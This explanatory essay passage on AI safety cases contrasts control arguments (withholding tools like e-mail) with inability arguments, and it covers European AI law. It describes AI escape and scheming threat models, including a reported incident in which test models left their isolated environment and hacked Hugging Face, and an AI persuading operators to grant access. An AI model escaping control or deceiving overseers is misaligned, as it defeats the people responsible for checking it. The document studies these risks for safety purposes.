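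Finally, a system might obtain a missing tool itself, so withholding tools protects least against systems that are good at obtaining them. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which it exchanges messages with researchers. If it is persuasive enough, it may talk them into giving it internet access. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

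### The safety team's argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that an AI developer might use into four kinds, and illustrated them with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond:

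| Kind of argument | The robber | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | He is an infant | It couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | He is in jail | It couldn't cause one given the measures that restrict it |
| Trustworthiness | He doesn't steal | It could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security firm says the diamond is safe | A credible AI adviser says it is safe |

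When the safety team says "A can't commit this fraud, because it has no account", it is making a control argument, not an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, likewise define inability as being incapable of something "even absent any safeguards". A would commit the fraud if someone lifted the restriction, so it is like the robber in jail. An inability argument would suit a model that usually fails even with an account, as B does, but only if B's two successes in 100 trials were rare enough to tolerate.

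The classification would change if nobody could realistically supply the missing means. An e-mail account takes minutes to set up, but hardly anyone has a uranium enrichment plant that a model could help to run. How easily someone could supply the means is a poor criterion of *ability*, but it is the right thing to consider when deciding how widely a safety argument applies.

Written out in full, the safety team's argument has three premises:

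1. To complete payment fraud by e-mail, A must have access to e-mail.
2. A has no access to e-mail in the chat product.
3. Nobody, including A, will give A access during the period in question.

It follows that A will not complete payment fraud by e-mail in that period.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is hard to dispute because access to e-mail is a minimum requirement. The same reasoning would fail for a tool that is helpful but not required, such as a calculator. The second premise is a fact about the product that an engineer can check.

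Nearly all the risk is in the third premise. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) states parts of it as separate claims. Its example of a control argument starts with a system that is capable of serious harm but restricted from causing it, then adds the claims that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its capabilities and that nobody will steal its weights. A company can support these two claims with evidence about its security and its plans, but not with A's test results.

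The conclusion also leaves open whether A is capable of payment fraud, whether a fraudster could use A's messages, and whether A would be safe with some other tool. A company that uses this argument to announce "our model can't commit fraud" is claiming much more than it has shown.

### When the argument lapses

An inability argument rests on different premises. Clymer and colleagues describe how a *red team*, whose job is to attack the system, would first list ways an unrestricted system could cause harm. The team then designs harmless *proxy tasks* that the system would have to manage if it were to carry out any item on the list. For the argument to hold, the system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning good enough to bring out whatever it can do, and must keep failing them throughout the *deployment window*, the period the safety case covers. The red team must also be about as good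 at finding harmful strategies as the people who will misuse the system, or the system itself.

So different events undermine the two arguments. Suppose, for the comparison, that B has passed all of these checks.

| Event | "A has no account" | "B fails even with an account" |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds an e-mail account | Lapses | Still holds |
| A thief runs the weights on his own computer | Lapses | Holds unless he improves B |
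| Someone invents a better scaffold, without e-mail | Still holds | May lapse if someone later adds e-mail too |
| It turns out that the testers elicited poor performance | Still holds | Lapses |

The last row shows an advantage of the safety team's argument. Even if A's true success rate with an account is 99% rather than 80%, A still completes no frauds without one. Testers who argue from inability have to worry about better prompts and scaffolds they didn't think of. Clymer and colleagues advise them to show a *margin of safety*, for example by finding that the system also fails at much easier versions of the task.

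Both arguments need an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues compare extending a deployment window to renewing a licence, which requires a new assessment. Goemans and colleagues want a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change. They add that open-source systems need a more future-proof case, because a developer can't take back a model that people have copied.

Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also asked how long the argument was meant to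 stay valid, since developers are trying to improve some of the capabilities it assumed the model lacked.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts DeepMind's argument and lists the remaining objections. One objection, rated high and still open, is that tools, scaffolding, memory and accumulated context might add a capability for stealth that the tested model lacked. The adapted case relies mainly on control, and the paper says there is a strong case for dropping the part about inability altogether. Relying on control doesn't make a missing tool a stronger argument than it was, and developers have to defend its absence as a restriction, with evidence that the restriction will stay in place.

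### How much a restriction is worth

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report on AI systems that escape human control, recommends restricting affordances, which governments and companies can do now. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to escape, and how much of each, so a rule based on capabilities would be hard to write. It is much easier to find out what a system has access to.

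They advise asking whether the system needs an affordance for its task at all, then considering every action the affordance would make possible and limiting the affordance through permissions. A system can also have a permission without the matching affordance, such as permission to post on a social media site it can't open. In their e-mail example, a system without the infrastructure for sending messages can't exercise its capability to communicate by e-mail. It still has the capability in their usage, as it would on the view that abilities outlast their means.

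Showing that a model would almost never succeed with an account can take thousands of trials, but an engineer can show that a product has no e-mail program by inspecting it. Inspection is harder if the product has a tool with many uses. A program that lets a model run code may also let it send messages, which is why the advice to consider *every* action matters.

Some harms also depend more on access than on skill. The reviewers of DeepMind's case cite two accidents to dispute its claim that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do severe damage. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These accidents are also a good reason to restrict access, since a system that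 can't change such software can't cause this kind of accident, however skilled it is.

Stix and colleagues don't expect the restrictions to be enough for long. Companies and governments will want systems that can do more, so they will give them more tools and permissions. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant them access, or find ways around the limits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put much more weight on that last possibility. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss a proposal to build an AI so persuasive that it could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. Its supporters thought this would be safe because the AI would only have to talk, without needing robots or a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could persuade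 people that well only if it could model them in detail and predict their reactions to whatever it said. They think such skills would be useful for nearly anything, and compare this to an AI trained to drive red cars, which would unsurprisingly be able to drive blue ones too.

This argument has two steps. The first is that a system's competence extends well beyond the uses its developer has in mind. That seems right about A, since writing a fraudulent letter to an accounts department takes mostly the same skills as writing an honest one. It is less certain as a general rule, since the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could handle ordinary biology but not the dangerous topics. However, those models lacked knowledge, not the ability to reason.

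The first step gives no reason to think the restriction will fail. A driver who can handle cars of any colour still can't drive without a car. The second step is that a sufficiently capable system would notice that its goals, whatever they were, would be easier to achieve outside its operators' control, and would be able to escape that control. Such a system would defeat the restriction, but it would need both goals of this kind and the skill to escape. Testing A on payment fraud gives no evidence that A has either.

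Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this only postpones the problem. They doubt that a system too weak to get around its restrictions could do anything important enough to justify the plan, and they think a lack of tools would not make a system safe if it were strong enough to be that useful. They apply this to AIs that would only write mathematical proofs, and ask which proof would stop the next developer from building something dangerous. This is a serious objection to plans for saving the world with a restricted superintelligence, but it has little force against a company that only wants a chat product to answer customers' questions. Not giving that product an e-mail account is a real safeguard, as long as someone checks that it still doesn't have one.

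### Tools in European law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a *model* from a *system*, which has further components such as a user interface. But officials may also consider a model's tools when they decide how risky it is. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a model can fall into this class because of its "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission can also designate a model individually, using criteria in Annex XIII.

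According to recital 111, which explains those criteria, the European Commission should make an overall assessment of factors including the model's training data, number of users, level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". In its published answers to questions about the Act, the Commission says tool use can be decisive under point (e) of the annex.

The wording doesn't exempt A from designation just because it has no tools. Tools are one criterion among several, and a model with none could still qualify on the others. It is also unclear from the recital whether a model "has access to" a tool that its provider doesn't supply but any customer could connect.

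The recital allows the Commission to designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of models above the Act's general threshold. Connecting A to e-mail would increase its impact even if its capabilities stayed the same, so the Commission doesn't have to decide whether a tool adds to a model's capabilities or only lets the model use them.

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they are meeting their duties. Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to these providers, covers model affordances in a separate appendix, 1.3.3. The European Commission cites three points of that appendix among the passages that bear on a model's autonomous capabilities and its use as an agent. A provider that follows the Code therefore has to consider what a model will be connected to as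 well as its weights.
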